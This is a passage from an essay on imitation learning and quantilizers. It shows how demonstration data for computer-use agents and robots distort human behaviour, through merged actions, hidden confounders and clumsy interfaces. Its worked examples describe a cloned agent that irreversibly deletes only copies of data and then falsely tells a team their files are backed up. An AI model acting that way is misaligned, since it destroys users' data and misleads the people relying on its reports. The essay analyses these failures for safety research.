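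The other exception is scrolling. Contractors could scroll only one step at a time, because that is what people are used to, while the model could scroll two or three steps at once. OpenAI merged repeated scrolls into the longer commands. This saves actions and looks harmless, but it changes what the record means. Suppose a contractor sees a piece of text $z_1$ and scrolls, reads the next piece $z_2$ and scrolls again, and then clicks a link at $z_3$. The original record is

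$$(z_1, \text{scroll 1}),\; (z_2, \text{scroll 1}),\; (z_3, \text{click}),$$

and after merging it becomes

$$(z_1, \text{scroll 2}),\; (z_3, \text{click}).$$

The contractor decided on the second scroll after reading $z_2$, but in the merged record that decision appears to follow from $z_1$ alone. A model trained on such records will sometimes take two steps at once where the person would have looked before taking the second. The harm is probably small with web pages, but it would not be small if someone merged "list the directory" and "delete the directory" into a single command.

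Giving people the same information as the agent also means that they don't work under natural conditions. The browser reduced pages to text and replaced images with their descriptions. It hid pages that overlapped too closely with the question or the reference answer, and it removed all search results from Reddit and Quora so that the model couldn't copy answers from there. Someone who wants a simple explanation may well look on Reddit first, but the contractors couldn't, so the demonstrations don't include that habit. They show how people research a question with this browser, which was all OpenAI needed.

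A year earlier, DeepMind had taken a different approach to shared controls, putting people and agents in the same virtual body. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes a simulated playroom full of toys and furniture, where two people each steered a robot. One received a prompt, such as to ask for an object, then explored the room and typed an instruction for the other to carry out. They used a mouse to look around, four keys to move, and a grab action to pick things up. The trained agent had much the same controls. The project recorded 610,608 episodes of up to two minutes each.

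Yet even here, the action spaces only roughly match. People and the agent use the same keys, but they don't necessarily make decisions at the same moments, and they can't express all the same things. A two-minute episode has 3,600 steps, or 30 per second, while the agent acts 15 times per second. Most of the steps contain no action, since people spend much of their time looking. People could also type any words, while the agent can produce only about 550 common ones, with a placeholder for everything else.

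### Steering the robot's own body

Roboticists put a person in the agent's place through teleoperation. The devices differ mainly in how they turn hand movements into robot movements.

With a leader-follower system, the operator moves an input arm, the leader, and the robot's arm copies it. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) surveys several of these systems. ALOHA is a low-cost system for two-armed tasks. GELLO's leader has joints that match the robot's, so when the operator bends the leader's elbow by 20 degrees, the robot's elbow can do the same. The operator also finds out immediately which positions the robot can't reach, because the leader can't reach them either.

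Virtual-reality systems track the operator's head and hands. Open-TeleVision sends the operator a stereo picture from a humanoid robot and converts the operator's head, wrist and finger movements into commands for the robot. This takes more computation than copying joint angles, because the software has to line up the operator's frame of reference with the robot's, scale the movements, and handle cases where the operator reaches further than the robot can. Researchers also use such equipment with simulated robots. In *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans* (2020), an operator with a headset and tracked controllers steers a simulated arm at a desk with a block, a drawer, a sliding door and three buttons. The operator has no assigned task and does whatever comes to mind.

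The simplest device is a 3D mouse, such as the SpaceMouse in the comparison by Akash and colleagues. The operator pushes, pulls or twists a knob, and the gripper moves or turns in that direction. The operator's hand hardly moves, so little of its natural motion can be recorded. People perform very differently with these devices.

A software agent's action is clear because it is a text command, but somebody must decide what counts as a robot's action. Suppose an operator pushes a drawer shut by commanding the gripper to move to a point 2 centimetres behind the drawer's front. The drawer stops the gripper at its front, so the commanded and measured positions differ by 2 centimetres. On many robots, the motors push because of this gap. A researcher who trains an agent on measured positions therefore teaches it to touch the drawer and stop. For this reason, Gao and colleagues want datasets to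 keep commands, measured motion and inferred actions distinguishable.

Putting a person in a robot's place is harder when the robot controls some of its own movement. On a humanoid robot, a controller continuously adjusts the legs and torso to keep it balanced while the operator attends to the arms. A monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, also titled *Physical AI* (2026), says recordings should separate what the operator supplied from what the stabilising controller added. Otherwise, a step to the left that the controller took to prevent a fall could be mistaken for one the operator chose, and only the operator's choices belong in a distribution of human actions.

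Collections of robot data are now large. According to the Shanghai monograph, DROID contains 76,000 trajectories from 564 scenes and about 350 hours of robot time, or about 17 seconds per trajectory. AgiBot World has just over a million trajectories from 100 robots. But some collections include trajectories that no human demonstrated. In BridgeData V2, a script produced 9,731 of the 60,096 trajectories, about a sixth. Scripted motions may be as good as any for training a capable robot, but someone estimating what a human would do has to remove them first.

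The monograph lists interfaces, delays and operators' styles as the main sources of bias in teleoperated demonstrations. It recommends storing an anonymous identifier for each operator, their level of training, the configuration of the interface and the hours they worked. With that information, a researcher can at least check whether an odd habit comes from one tired operator or is shared by everyone who used a certain device.

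Sometimes the operator takes over only when the robot is about to fail. Gao and colleagues describe a robot that misses a mug, after which an operator corrects the movement and the robot resumes by itself. A takeover puts a person in the AI's position more literally than a full demonstration does, because the person starts with the gripper beside the mug, where someone performing the whole task would rarely end up. But operators take over only when something alarms them, so the record leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. The record also has to distinguish the action the robot proposed from the one the person carried out, or a model could learn from the wrong one.

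Some researchers collect demonstrations without a robot. With UMI, a person carries a handheld version of the robot's gripper with a camera on its wrist. Since the gripper has the same shape as the robot's, the recordings need less conversion than videos of bare hands. They still need calibration, correction for delays, and a check that a robot arm could have made the movement.

### Giving the agent the person's mouse and keyboard

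People and agents can also share an action space if the agent is built to use the interface people already use. Many recent agents operate an ordinary computer this way, looking at screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. A person can then work on their own machine, with familiar programs and settings, and the recording is already close to the agent's format.

In *OPENCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an open collection on this principle. Their recording program runs in the background on the demonstrator's own computer. It saves a video of the screen, the mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, a structured description of windows and buttons used by screen readers for blind people. The demonstrators came from crowd-working platforms and annotation companies. They chose from a list of about 200 applications and websites, and could review and edit each recording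 before submitting it. The published dataset has 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, averaging 18.6 steps each.

A demonstration recorded nearly in the agent's format still needs some conversion. A single task can generate thousands of small events, but the agent's action space has only about a dozen actions, such as clicking at a position or writing a string. Wang and colleagues compress the events with fixed rules. The right-hand column below follows from those rules.

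| What the person does | What the dataset keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the mouse, then clicks or drags | Start and end positions | The path, including any hesitation over another button |
| Scrolls several times in one direction | One scroll with the total distance | Each stop, and the decision to go on |
| Types a sentence | One string of text | The separate keystrokes and their rhythm |
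| Holds Ctrl and presses C | One keyboard shortcut | The separate presses |

Merging scrolls creates the same problem as in WebGPT, because a decision the person made after seeing more of the page is now attributed to an earlier screen.

Each action needs a matching screenshot from just before it. If the researchers took the screenshot at the moment of the click, the pointer would already be on the right button, and a model could learn to click wherever the pointer is. To prevent this, they go back to the moment when the mouse began to move, and from there back to the last frame that looks different. As a result, anything the person noticed while moving the mouse, such as a tooltip with a warning, is missing from the observation that supposedly led to the click.

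The biggest addition to the demonstrations is written reasoning for every step, which is added after recording. Wang and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write it because a model trained on the screenshots and actions alone succeeded at only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a standard test of computer use. Claude is given the goal, the history, the screenshots and the action the person actually took, and it writes thoughts that would lead to that action, including plans, memories and reflections on earlier mistakes. The team found that these thoughts greatly improved performance. But they aren't the demonstrator's thoughts. If the administrator skips a directory because a colleague once warned her about it, Claude has to find a reason on the screen, and the agent learns that reason instead of hers.

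The same process judges whether each step was correct. Wang and colleagues deliberately allowed demonstrators to make mistakes, since a flawless demonstration can't teach an agent to recover from an error. A model compares the screenshots before and after each action, and training ignores the steps the model marks as wrong or redundant. This removes many slips, but it could also remove some caution. For example, opening the backup folder a second time to be sure changes nothing, so the model may well mark it as redundant. If so, the cloned agent would double-check less often than the people it learned from.

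Cua's toolkit supports both this route and the strict one. Cua's *Demonstration-Guided Skills* describes recording a person working on a remote desktop, converting the recording into a list of actions with captions from a vision model, and giving that list to an agent as a guide. The agent can then repeat the workflow with different inputs. A developer could easily measure how the stricter setup affects people by having the same person do the same task once from still screenshots and once on a live desktop, and comparing the results.

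Data suppliers often organise such work around invented tasks. For *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (Feizi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), annotators at a data-labelling company thought up and carried out more than 10,000 everyday tasks in 87 open-source programs, such as drafting a document or editing a spreadsheet. The team mainly wanted realistic screenshots in which to label buttons and menus, so it hardly mattered that the tasks were invented.

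In April 2026, Meta tried to record real work instead. Toohey (2026) reports in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* that the company announced the Model Capability Initiative, a tool that would log its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its models. Meta argued that agents for everyday computer tasks need real examples of how people use computers. More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the tool. Meta then allowed staff to pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption.

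A pause button is a reasonable concession to employees, but it makes the record less representative. People will presumably use it for private, embarrassing or sensitive work, and sensitive work is where an agent most needs examples of how careful people are. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta paused the programme in June because it had left sensitive data exposed. In September, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) reported its suspension after the protests and an internal leak of the collected information.

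Recording people at their real jobs comes closest to showing how they normally work, but it also captures whatever else is on their screens, including private information. Giving annotators invented files, such as a made-up spreadsheet, avoids this privacy risk, but it also means they have no real data to lose if they make a mistake.

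## Does the person know only what the agent knows?

An annotator who opens an invented spreadsheet knows little about it beyond what is on the screen. But an administrator working on her company's own server may remember last month's crash, know which customers still need old invoices, and phone a colleague when she is unsure. None of this passes through the agent's shell, so the recorded observation $z$ omits it, even though it may determine what she types.

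Christiano's reply in *Against mimicry* is right that a predictor can account for information only the person has, but accurate prediction isn't enough for an agent that acts on it. A model could predict perfectly how often people delete a directory and still be unable to distinguish safe deletions from unsafe ones, which the agent needs to do when it acts.

### The missing phone call

Suppose the administrator phones the colleague who runs the backups before deciding whether to delete an old project directory. In 90% of cases he has a backup, and she deletes the directory. In the other 10% he doesn't, and she keeps it. The recording doesn't include the call, and the directory listing looks the same either way.

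Let $h$ be the hidden fact, "backup" or "no backup". Her policy $\pi$ depends on $h$, but a model trained by behaviour cloning sees only $z$, so the best it can learn is her average behaviour:

$$\hat\pi(\text{delete}\mid z)=\sum_h P(h\mid z)\,\pi(\text{delete}\mid z,h)=0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0=0.9.$$

No model could predict her choices better from the listing alone. But an agent that samples its actions from this prediction deletes 90% of directories whether or not they have a backup. In $0.1\times 0.9=9\%$ of cases it destroys the only copy of something, which she never does. In another 9% it keeps a directory it could safely have deleted.

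A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ that ranks actions by space freed does slightly worse. Deletion ranks highest and has a base probability of 0.9, so it fills the whole top tenth and the agent always deletes. This destroys the only copy in 10% of cases.

The result depends on how common backups are:

| Directories with a backup | Only copies the person destroys | Only copies a perfect copy of her destroys | Only copies a quantilizer destroys ($q=0.1$) |
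|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 0.99% | 1% |
| 90% | 0% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 0% | 9% | 90% |

In the last row, the administrator almost always finds no backup and leaves the directory alone. The quantilizer's only information is that people sometimes delete, and it deletes every time.

This appears to contradict Carey's theorem, since the administrator causes no harm and ten times her harm is therefore zero. But the theorem assigns each action a single expected harm $c(a)$, the same for the person and the agent. Here, her deletions cause no harm because she deletes only when there is a backup, while an agent that deletes regardless causes a loss one time in ten. If $c(\text{delete})=0.1$, the base distribution has an expected harm of $0.9\times 0.1=0.09$, the bound is 0.9, and the quantilizer's 0.1 is well within it. The guarantee therefore holds relative to a copy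 of the administrator that deletes as often as she does but without regard to backups, not relative to the administrator herself.

A company that inspected its recordings would not notice the problem, because every deletion in them was harmless. Its estimate of $k$, the average loss in the demonstrations, would be zero, and collecting more demonstrations would only make the 90% figure more precise.

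### What the theory says

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) use "imitation gap" to mean the difference between a teacher's policy and the policy a student can learn from it. They prove that a student who sees less than its teacher learns the teacher's policy averaged over the situations the student can't tell apart. The administrator calculation is a simple case of this result.

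The Poisoned Doors example shows that averaging can also remove the sensible choice. There are four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but needs a code, which an agent can find by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give a reward of −2. A teacher who knows which door is good opens it immediately. A student who doesn't know learns to pick one of those three at random, for an average reward of $(2-2-2)/3=-2/3$. The student would do better to work out the code, but no demonstration shows this because the teacher never needed to do it. Likewise, the administrator's recordings never show her checking for a backup in the shell, because she has already asked by phone.

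Weihs and colleagues also varied how far teachers and students could see in a simulated grid where they had to find a goal. Students learned nearly the best possible policy when both saw equally far, and did much worse when the teacher saw even slightly farther. The teachers were computer programs, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't measure how much human demonstrators rely on extra information.

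Their remedy, ADVISOR, imitates the teacher where the student can reproduce the teacher's choices and learns from reward elsewhere. This works well when the reward is right. On the server, the reward would be gigabytes freed. The agent would pursue it most freely where the administrator had relied on something the agent couldn't see, which is the behavior a quantilizer is supposed to prevent.

Statisticians call a hidden fact like the backup a confounder, because it affects both the action and the result. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a test for whether imitation can work despite confounders. The test uses a diagram of what causes what in the task. It is complete, meaning that it settles whether the diagram and the demonstrations alone make imitation feasible. When the test fails, further numerical knowledge about the expert's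 behaviour may still make imitation possible. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the approach to tasks with several actions in a row. In its example, a driver hears car horns, but the learner has only pictures.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes confounders that the expert sees and the learner doesn't from noise that neither sees. The phone call is the first kind. A bump that shakes both a vehicle's camera and the operator's hand on the joystick is the second kind, and a model trained on the recording learns to jerk the controls whenever the picture shakes. The paper's method uses earlier parts of the recording to correct for such noise, and it outperformed previous causal methods on simulated control tasks.

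History can also reveal what the expert knew, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains. If the administrator restored a file from the backup an hour ago, the transcript shows that a backup exists. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) introduces two algorithms that use a causal diagram to choose their inputs. They learned long simulated tasks with hidden confounders, sometimes surpassing the expert, while every method that ignored the causal structure failed. But these methods need some recorded trace of the hidden fact, which the phone call doesn't leave.

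### Acting on a guess

The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* explains that drawing an action from the averaged policy is mathematically the same as guessing the hidden fact and then acting as if one had observed it. In effect, the agent guesses "backup" nine times in ten, then deletes the directory as confidently as someone who had just confirmed by phone that it was a backup.

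An agent learns to ask questions as often as the recorded people do. They seldom ask in the recordings because they already know the answer or can find it elsewhere, so the agent seldom asks whether there is a backup, even when it doesn't know and should. According to the post, this mechanism caused hallucinations in GPT-2 and GPT-3 and will probably persist in more capable models, because the training objective never rewards a model for knowing the limits of its knowledge. Reinforcement learning does reward that, but it can also teach the model to exploit flaws in the reward.

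The error can grow after the first action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on the expert's choices and their results, but not on what the expert was told, learns that opening a box always leads to a prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, treats that choice as evidence of where the prize is, and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

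On the server, every recorded deletion happened when there was a backup, so

$$P(\text{backup}\mid \text{delete})=1, \qquad\text{but}\qquad P(\text{backup}\mid do(\text{delete}))=0.9.$$

The $do$ marks an action that the agent chose without knowing the hidden fact, so the action is not evidence of that fact. An agent that treats its own action as evidence will delete a directory and then behave as the administrator did after her deletions. It may tell the project team that their files are safe in the backup, or fill the freed space with something else, which makes recovery harder.

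Ortega and colleagues propose that the agent treat all its past actions as $do$ actions and learn only from their effects. This removes the false certainty, but it needs a causal model, which the recordings alone don't supply. The agent's first decision is still to delete 90% of the time, but it no longer concludes from its own deletion that a backup exists.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) examines tasks in which the expert knows a fact that is hidden from the learner at first but revealed by later observations. In one task, the learer chooses among five levers and, after each pull, gets an unreliable signal of whether it chose the right one. The expert knows the right lever and usually pulls it. In some settings, a cloned policy picks a lever at random and keeps pulling it, because the expert nearly always pulled the same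 lever. After 2,000 pulls, the policy is still right only one time in five. A learner that does not treat its own past pulls as evidence of which lever is right matches the expert whenever the signal carries any information.

The paper proves that learners can eventually match the expert if they train on the situations their own actions lead to, for instance with the expert saying what to do there. This requires that observations eventually reveal the hidden fact and that early mistakes are recoverable. The result also concerns average performance over a very long run, so a few bad early decisions don't affect it. With a deletion, one bad early decision causes the whole loss, so it doesn't help that the agent may well discover the next morning that there was no backup.

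### Showing the person only what the agent sees

The obvious remedy is to take away the demonstrator's extra information. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, advises robot builders in *Imitation Learning on Real-World Robots* that they should be able to do the task themselves by looking only at the camera images. *Open-TeleVision* (2024) makes the related point that operators who watch the robot directly can't be sure the recording contains what the agent will need. Its system instead streams the robot's view to a headset and turns the robot's camera with the operator's head, so when the operator looks around, the robot does too.

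Restricting the demonstrator to what the agent sees can help considerably. In *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* (Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues, 2026), a practised operator drove a small wheeled robot that pushed boxes into a hole. The operator watched the whole floor for one set of demonstrations and saw only the live picture from the robot's camera for another. Every policy they tested moved boxes substantially faster when trained on the camera-only set, even though such demonstrations may look less efficient to someone who can see the whole floor. The study used only one operator, and each score averages three runs.

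But what people already know can get around a restricted view. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team placed a block outside a two-armed robot's initial view. The robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand. The team trained policies on three kinds of demonstration and tested each 30 times:

| How the operator knew where the block was | Chose the correct hand | Picked and placed the block |
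|---|---|---|
| Saw it directly, standing in the room | 50% | 33% |
| Knew beforehand, while using the robot's view | 53% | 40% |
| Leaned the robot over to look, then chose | 100% | 60% |

Choosing a hand at random would be correct half the time. Giving operators the robot's view made almost no difference when they already knew the answer. Making them look for the block through the robot's camera before choosing did help, because the recording then contained the reason for the choice. The same problem of prior knowledge would arise with an administrator who has only the agent's shell but has worked on the server for years. OpenAI addressed a small part of this problem by giving WebGPT a list of past actions, since its contractors could remember what they had done.

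Suppose the administrator really can't use the phone and has no other way to learn about backups, so she becomes cautious and deletes only 5% of directories, at random. One in ten of these has no backup, so she destroys an only copy in 0.5% of cases. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ makes deletion ten times as likely, so it deletes 50% of directories and destroys an only copy in 5% of cases. This is ten times her rate, the most the theorem allows. She makes mistakes that she would have avoided with a phone, but the guarantee is now relative to a real person's behaviour. If she refuses to delete anything without confirmation, the quantilizer deletes nothing either.

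The drawback is that she frees much less space and works in a way she normally wouldn't. The company could instead hire someone who has never seen the server, but an outsider would also lack the knowledge that makes her good at the job. Robot operators work somewhat less skillfully when they rely on a poor camera view, and headsets tire them. In the Maniformer team's tests, people felt discomfort after about 19 minutes on average in a virtual-reality headset, compared with 62 minutes at an ordinary screen.

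In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid from human demonstrators some of what the agent could see. The demonstrators steered a robot arm to fit a peg into a matching hole, while software masked the hole's shape on their screens. The training data kept the unmasked images. Unable to see the shape, people found the fit by trial and error, and the robot learned to do the same. After training on square and star-shaped pegs, it inserted an unfamiliar ellipse 96% of the time, compared with 17% when the demonstrators had seen the hole's shape.

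For most peg shapes, the masked operators needed between one and a half and three times as many steps. When Zisselman and colleagues covered the picture with random noise instead, the heaviest noise reduced the operators' success rate to 58%, and most of the robot's results fell as well. Masking is a clever way to get demonstrations of searching, but it is odd evidence of what people would do, because people who can see a hole don't feel around for it.

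Researchers can also adjust what both the person and the agent see. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) had 18 novices use a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. Some saw the hand itself, and others saw only points at its joints and fingertips. The group whose display highlighted the thumb and index finger succeeded in 441 of 600 trials, compared with 320 for those who saw the hand itself. Yet the highlighted group's demonstrations produced the worst policy of the three novice groups (46.3% success) when the agent received the usual depth data and joint readings, and the best (57.3%) when it received the positions of the points. The two policies also had different designs, so the inputs may not explain all of the gain.

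This suggests that anyone who builds a front end for a server should check what information it adds. If it shows backed-up directories in green, the administrator will delete green directories, so the agent's text also needs to say which directories have backups.

### Recording the check or sharing the phone

Instead of taking the phone away, the company could ask the administrator to record what she learned from it. She might type a note such as "Backup confirmed by phone" before deleting the directory. A human reader could then see why she deleted it, but the note may not help the agent at all.

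If the model learns to predict the note as one of its outputs, the agent will write "Backup confirmed by phone" in 90% of cases without phoning anyone, then read its own note and delete the directory. Ortega and colleagues describe the same mistake, using a box where this example has a note. The answer has to reach the agent as an observation from outside, which it can't produce by predicting what a person would write. Written thoughts like those SWE-agent collects help explain how people reason from what is on the screen, but they can't supply facts that never appeared there.

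It is better to record the check itself. The administrator could look up the backup with a command, so that the reply becomes part of $z$. Then the recordings show deletion after one reply and restraint after the other:

$$D(\text{delete}\mid z,\text{backup})=1,\qquad D(\text{delete}\mid z,\text{no backup})=0.$$

A quantilizer can't give any probability to an action with a base probability of zero, so it no longer deletes an only copy after a check comes back negative. It must also run the check in the first place, so if it can score higher by skipping it, the recordings must show that people don't delete before checking.

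Working only through the agent's interface makes the person's behavior somewhat less natural. The administrator may trust a colleague more than a catalogue of backups, or ask him three things in one call that she would never type as separate queries. She might also stop making some checks because they take so long through a shell.

If no command can provide the information a colleague gives the administrator, the company can let the agent ask him too. The administrator would message him through the same channel during recording that the agent would later use when working alone. This preserves more of her ordinary behaviour than banning the phone, but it takes up the colleague's time and gives the agent access to another person and perhaps to private information. He may also answer the agent differently. For example, he might tell the administrator "yes, but wait until Friday" and tell the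 agent only "yes".

No company can give an agent access to everything its staff know. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* calls a complete record impractical because so much information is implicit in ordinary interactions, and warns that the agent gives no sign when something is missing. A researcher could look for gaps by applying Hugging Face's rule to text, asking other administrators to read the transcript up to just before a deletion and say what they would do next. If they regularly want to check something that the original demonstrator didn't, she probably knew something that isn't in the transcript, though she may just have been less careful.

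Even with a complete record, the person and the agent would not know the same things. The same post gives the example of a person and an agent who see the same sum and can use a calculator for a small penalty. A person who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses the calculator, so an agent that learns from that person also rarely uses it, even if the agent is bad at arithmetic.

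## How much skill is lost through an unfamiliar interface?

An administrator can know exactly which files she wants to move and still make a mess of moving them through a shell. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) write this problem down for robot arms. A person has an internal policy $\pi_H$, which is what they would do if the robot's arm were their own. They have to express it through some control device $x$, so the states $s$ and actions $a$ that reach the dataset follow

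$$(s,a)\sim\phi_x(\pi_H(s),\rho).$$

Here $\rho$ describes how the world responds to actions, and $\phi_x$ describes all the ways the device changes the person's intended actions. For instance, a joystick makes straight lines easy, so joystick recordings will tend to contain more of them than the same person's free hand would produce.

The effect on the base distribution $D$ depends on what changes. If the administrator types the same commands she would have chosen anyway, only more slowly, the sequence of screens and commands stays the same, and so does $D$. If she gets more of them wrong, $D$ contains more failed attempts. If she picks another plan because her usual one is hard to type, $D$ shifts towards plans that suit the shell. And if some people struggle with a device that others use easily, $D$ depends heavily on who gave the demonstrations. Researchers mostly measure time and success,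 which are easy to measure. There is less evidence on changes of plan, which probably matter more for a quantilizer.

### Time and failures

For their phone-based system, Rayyan, Gilles and Cui (2026), in *TeleDex*, strapped a phone to the operator's wrist. The robot's arm follows the phone's movement, and the robot's fingers copy the fingers that the phone's front camera sees. Seven people who had never used the system tried it for two minutes and then did three tasks:

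| Task | Bare hands | Through the robot (mean ± standard deviation) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six pick-and-place moves | 23 s | 74.0 ± 39.0 s | 3.2 |
| Pressing marked piano keys | 21 s | 75.8 ± 19.7 s | 3.6 |
| Opening an egg carton and taking out the contents | 7 s | 18.7 ± 6.6 s | 2.7 |

The gap is probably larger in ordinary work, because the bare-hands times come from someone working at a pace suited to teaching the task, and the robot times leave out failed trials.

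Failures depend much more on the task. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FOMI*, built a scissor-shaped handle that works in two ways. A person can hold it and grip objects directly with its jaws, or use it to steer a robot arm. Three people with no experience of operating robots used it both ways. They also steered the robot with GELLO's jointed input arm and with virtual-reality controllers. Everyone did three ten-minute sessions per task and device, in random order. An attempt failed if it needed more than two retries or if the operator ruined the set-up, for instance by breaking a chip. The pooled counts give these success rates:

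| Task | VR controllers, with robot | GELLO, with robot | Scissor handle, with robot | Scissor handle, no robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move two fragile chips | 2% | 45% | 67% | 88% |
| Insert a tube | 14% | 35% | 65% | 90% |
| Open a zipped pouch | 47% | 68% | 82% | 85% |
| Wash a dish | 83% | 74% | 88% | 83% |

The last two columns are the most informative because the same people hold the same handle in both. With the robot in between, they can no longer feel how hard they are gripping. Averaged over the tasks, their output fell from 17.8 to 8.4 successful demonstrations per ten minutes, and accuracy fell almost only on the chips and the tube. Washing a dish took longer through the robot but went wrong no more often, even with the VR controllers. From the VR recordings alone, one would conclude that these three people wash dishes well but can hardly ever move a chip. With three operators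 the exact percentages mean little, but a spread from 2% to 83% on one device is hard to explain by chance.

An awkward device can also widen the differences between people. The three adults in the comparison by Akash and colleagues were between 28 and 85 years old, and none had used the controllers before. Each practised for 15 minutes per interface and then recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a cube in a bowl. The researchers trained a separate robot policy on each person's data from each interface and tested it 30 times. The three policies trained on own-hand demonstrations performed about equally well, while the performance of those trained on 3D mouse and VR controller demonstrations varied widely between people.

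Everyone in that study used the 3D mouse first, the VR controllers second and their own hands last, so they had the advantage of more practice at the task when they used their hands. But practice can't explain why they did so much worse with the VR controllers than with the mouse, since they used the mouse first.

Shen and colleagues found that demonstrations made through the robot, though clumsier, trained better policies than demonstrations made with a hand-held device. With 25 demonstrations per task, policies trained on the robot demonstrations succeeded in 70.5% of trials, and those trained on the hand-held demonstrations in 42.0%. Collecting demonstrations through the robot is slower, but the advantage remains when collection time is roughly equal. At the measured rates, 25 demonstrations through the robot take about 30 minutes, in which the same people could make about 53 with the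 hand-held device. Policies trained on 50 hand-held demonstrations succeeded in only 59.1% of trials. Shen and colleagues think this is probably because recordings made on the robot already match its cameras and movements.

A trained robot's success rate is a poor measure of how much skill its teachers lost through the device, because a developer who wants a capable robot can discard the failed attempts and lose only time. Discarding them is harder to justify when estimating what people would do, since the device caused some of the failures but the person would have made others anyway, and the recording alone doesn't show which are which.

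### Working around the controls

A device may change how people do a task even when they complete it. Li and colleagues tested this in a well-controlled study with a single demonstrator, who began with no experience of any of the three methods: guiding the robot's arm by hand, VR controllers, and a 3D mouse. After practising each equally, the demonstrator recorded 100 demonstrations per method for each of three tasks, switching methods every ten recordings and starting from marked positions.

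The same person did the same tasks from the same starting positions with each interface, but the recorded movements differed. Guiding the arm by hand gave consistent movements in the two tasks that needed no strong pressure, opening a drawer and turning a glass upside down. Recordings from the VR controllers and the 3D mouse covered more of the space, and their actions in similar positions were less consistent. Policies trained on the hand-guided data did best on both tasks.

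The third task, pressing a hand-sanitiser pump, had the opposite result. Hand-guiding records where the arm went but not how hard the person pressed, so during replay the arm touched the pump without operating it. The researchers added a correction that got the pump to work but made the recorded actions jerky.

In a second part of the study, twelve students, half of them experts in training robots, used all three methods. The trouble with remote control came from rotation, which they found unintuitive with the VR controllers because they had to keep releasing a button and resetting their hand position to turn further. This breaks a twist of the wrist into short turns with pauses between them, and an agent trained by behaviour cloning will learn the pauses too.

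The 3D mouse has a different bias. Li and colleagues describe its users as in effect pressing a button for each direction of movement. Suppose an operator wants to move the gripper 30 centimetres right and 40 centimetres up. A free hand would go 50 centimetres along the diagonal. Moving along one axis at a time takes 70 centimetres and may run into something the diagonal would have missed. If every operator moves this way, a quantilizer can't choose the diagonal.

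People also avoid what they find painful. The clearest evidence comes from software development, and concerns whole tasks rather than single commands. METR (2026) paid 57 experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects, and randomly allowed AI tools on some tasks and forbade them on others. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One explained, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours". Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

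If demonstrators choose their own tasks, those that are awkward to do through the interface may therefore never enter the dataset. Assigning fixed tasks, which METR is considering for its own studies, solves part of this problem, but people can still abandon a task halfway or find an easier way to do it. An administrator who hates editing files by line number might delete a broken configuration file and restore the default, even though she would have corrected one line in her own editor. This is plausible for a shell, but it extrapolates from a finding about tasks to the choice of commands.

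### Unfamiliar code or unfamiliar tools?

A much-cited figure for how badly outsiders do at software work comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They took real issues from one of METR's internal code repositories, recorded how long the repository's maintainers needed to fix them, and gave them to outside contractors too. The contractors were skilled professionals. For four issues there are times for both groups:

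| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Score of the contractor's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a missing folder | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1.0 |
| Correct the weights in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 0.25 |
| One half of a two-part issue (slightly changed for the contractor) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1.0 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 |

A score of 1 means that the maintainers could accept the fix as it was, and 0.25 that it needed changes first.

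Most of the difference these ratios show probably came from the contractors' lack of knowledge rather than from the unfamiliar interface. They had never seen the code, and they had gaps in their general knowledge, asking questions such as "what is DVC?" DVC is a program for managing data and the steps that process it, and it would have been just as unfamiliar to them in their favourite editor. The language models knew the tools and techniques but struggled with the wider context of the codebase. An agent trained on these contractors' demonstrations might therefore learn to look up a lot that it already knows.

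Some of the time people lose is due to the set-up. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of contractors making 50 attempts at other tasks in the same environment as the AI agents. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to forward a network port.

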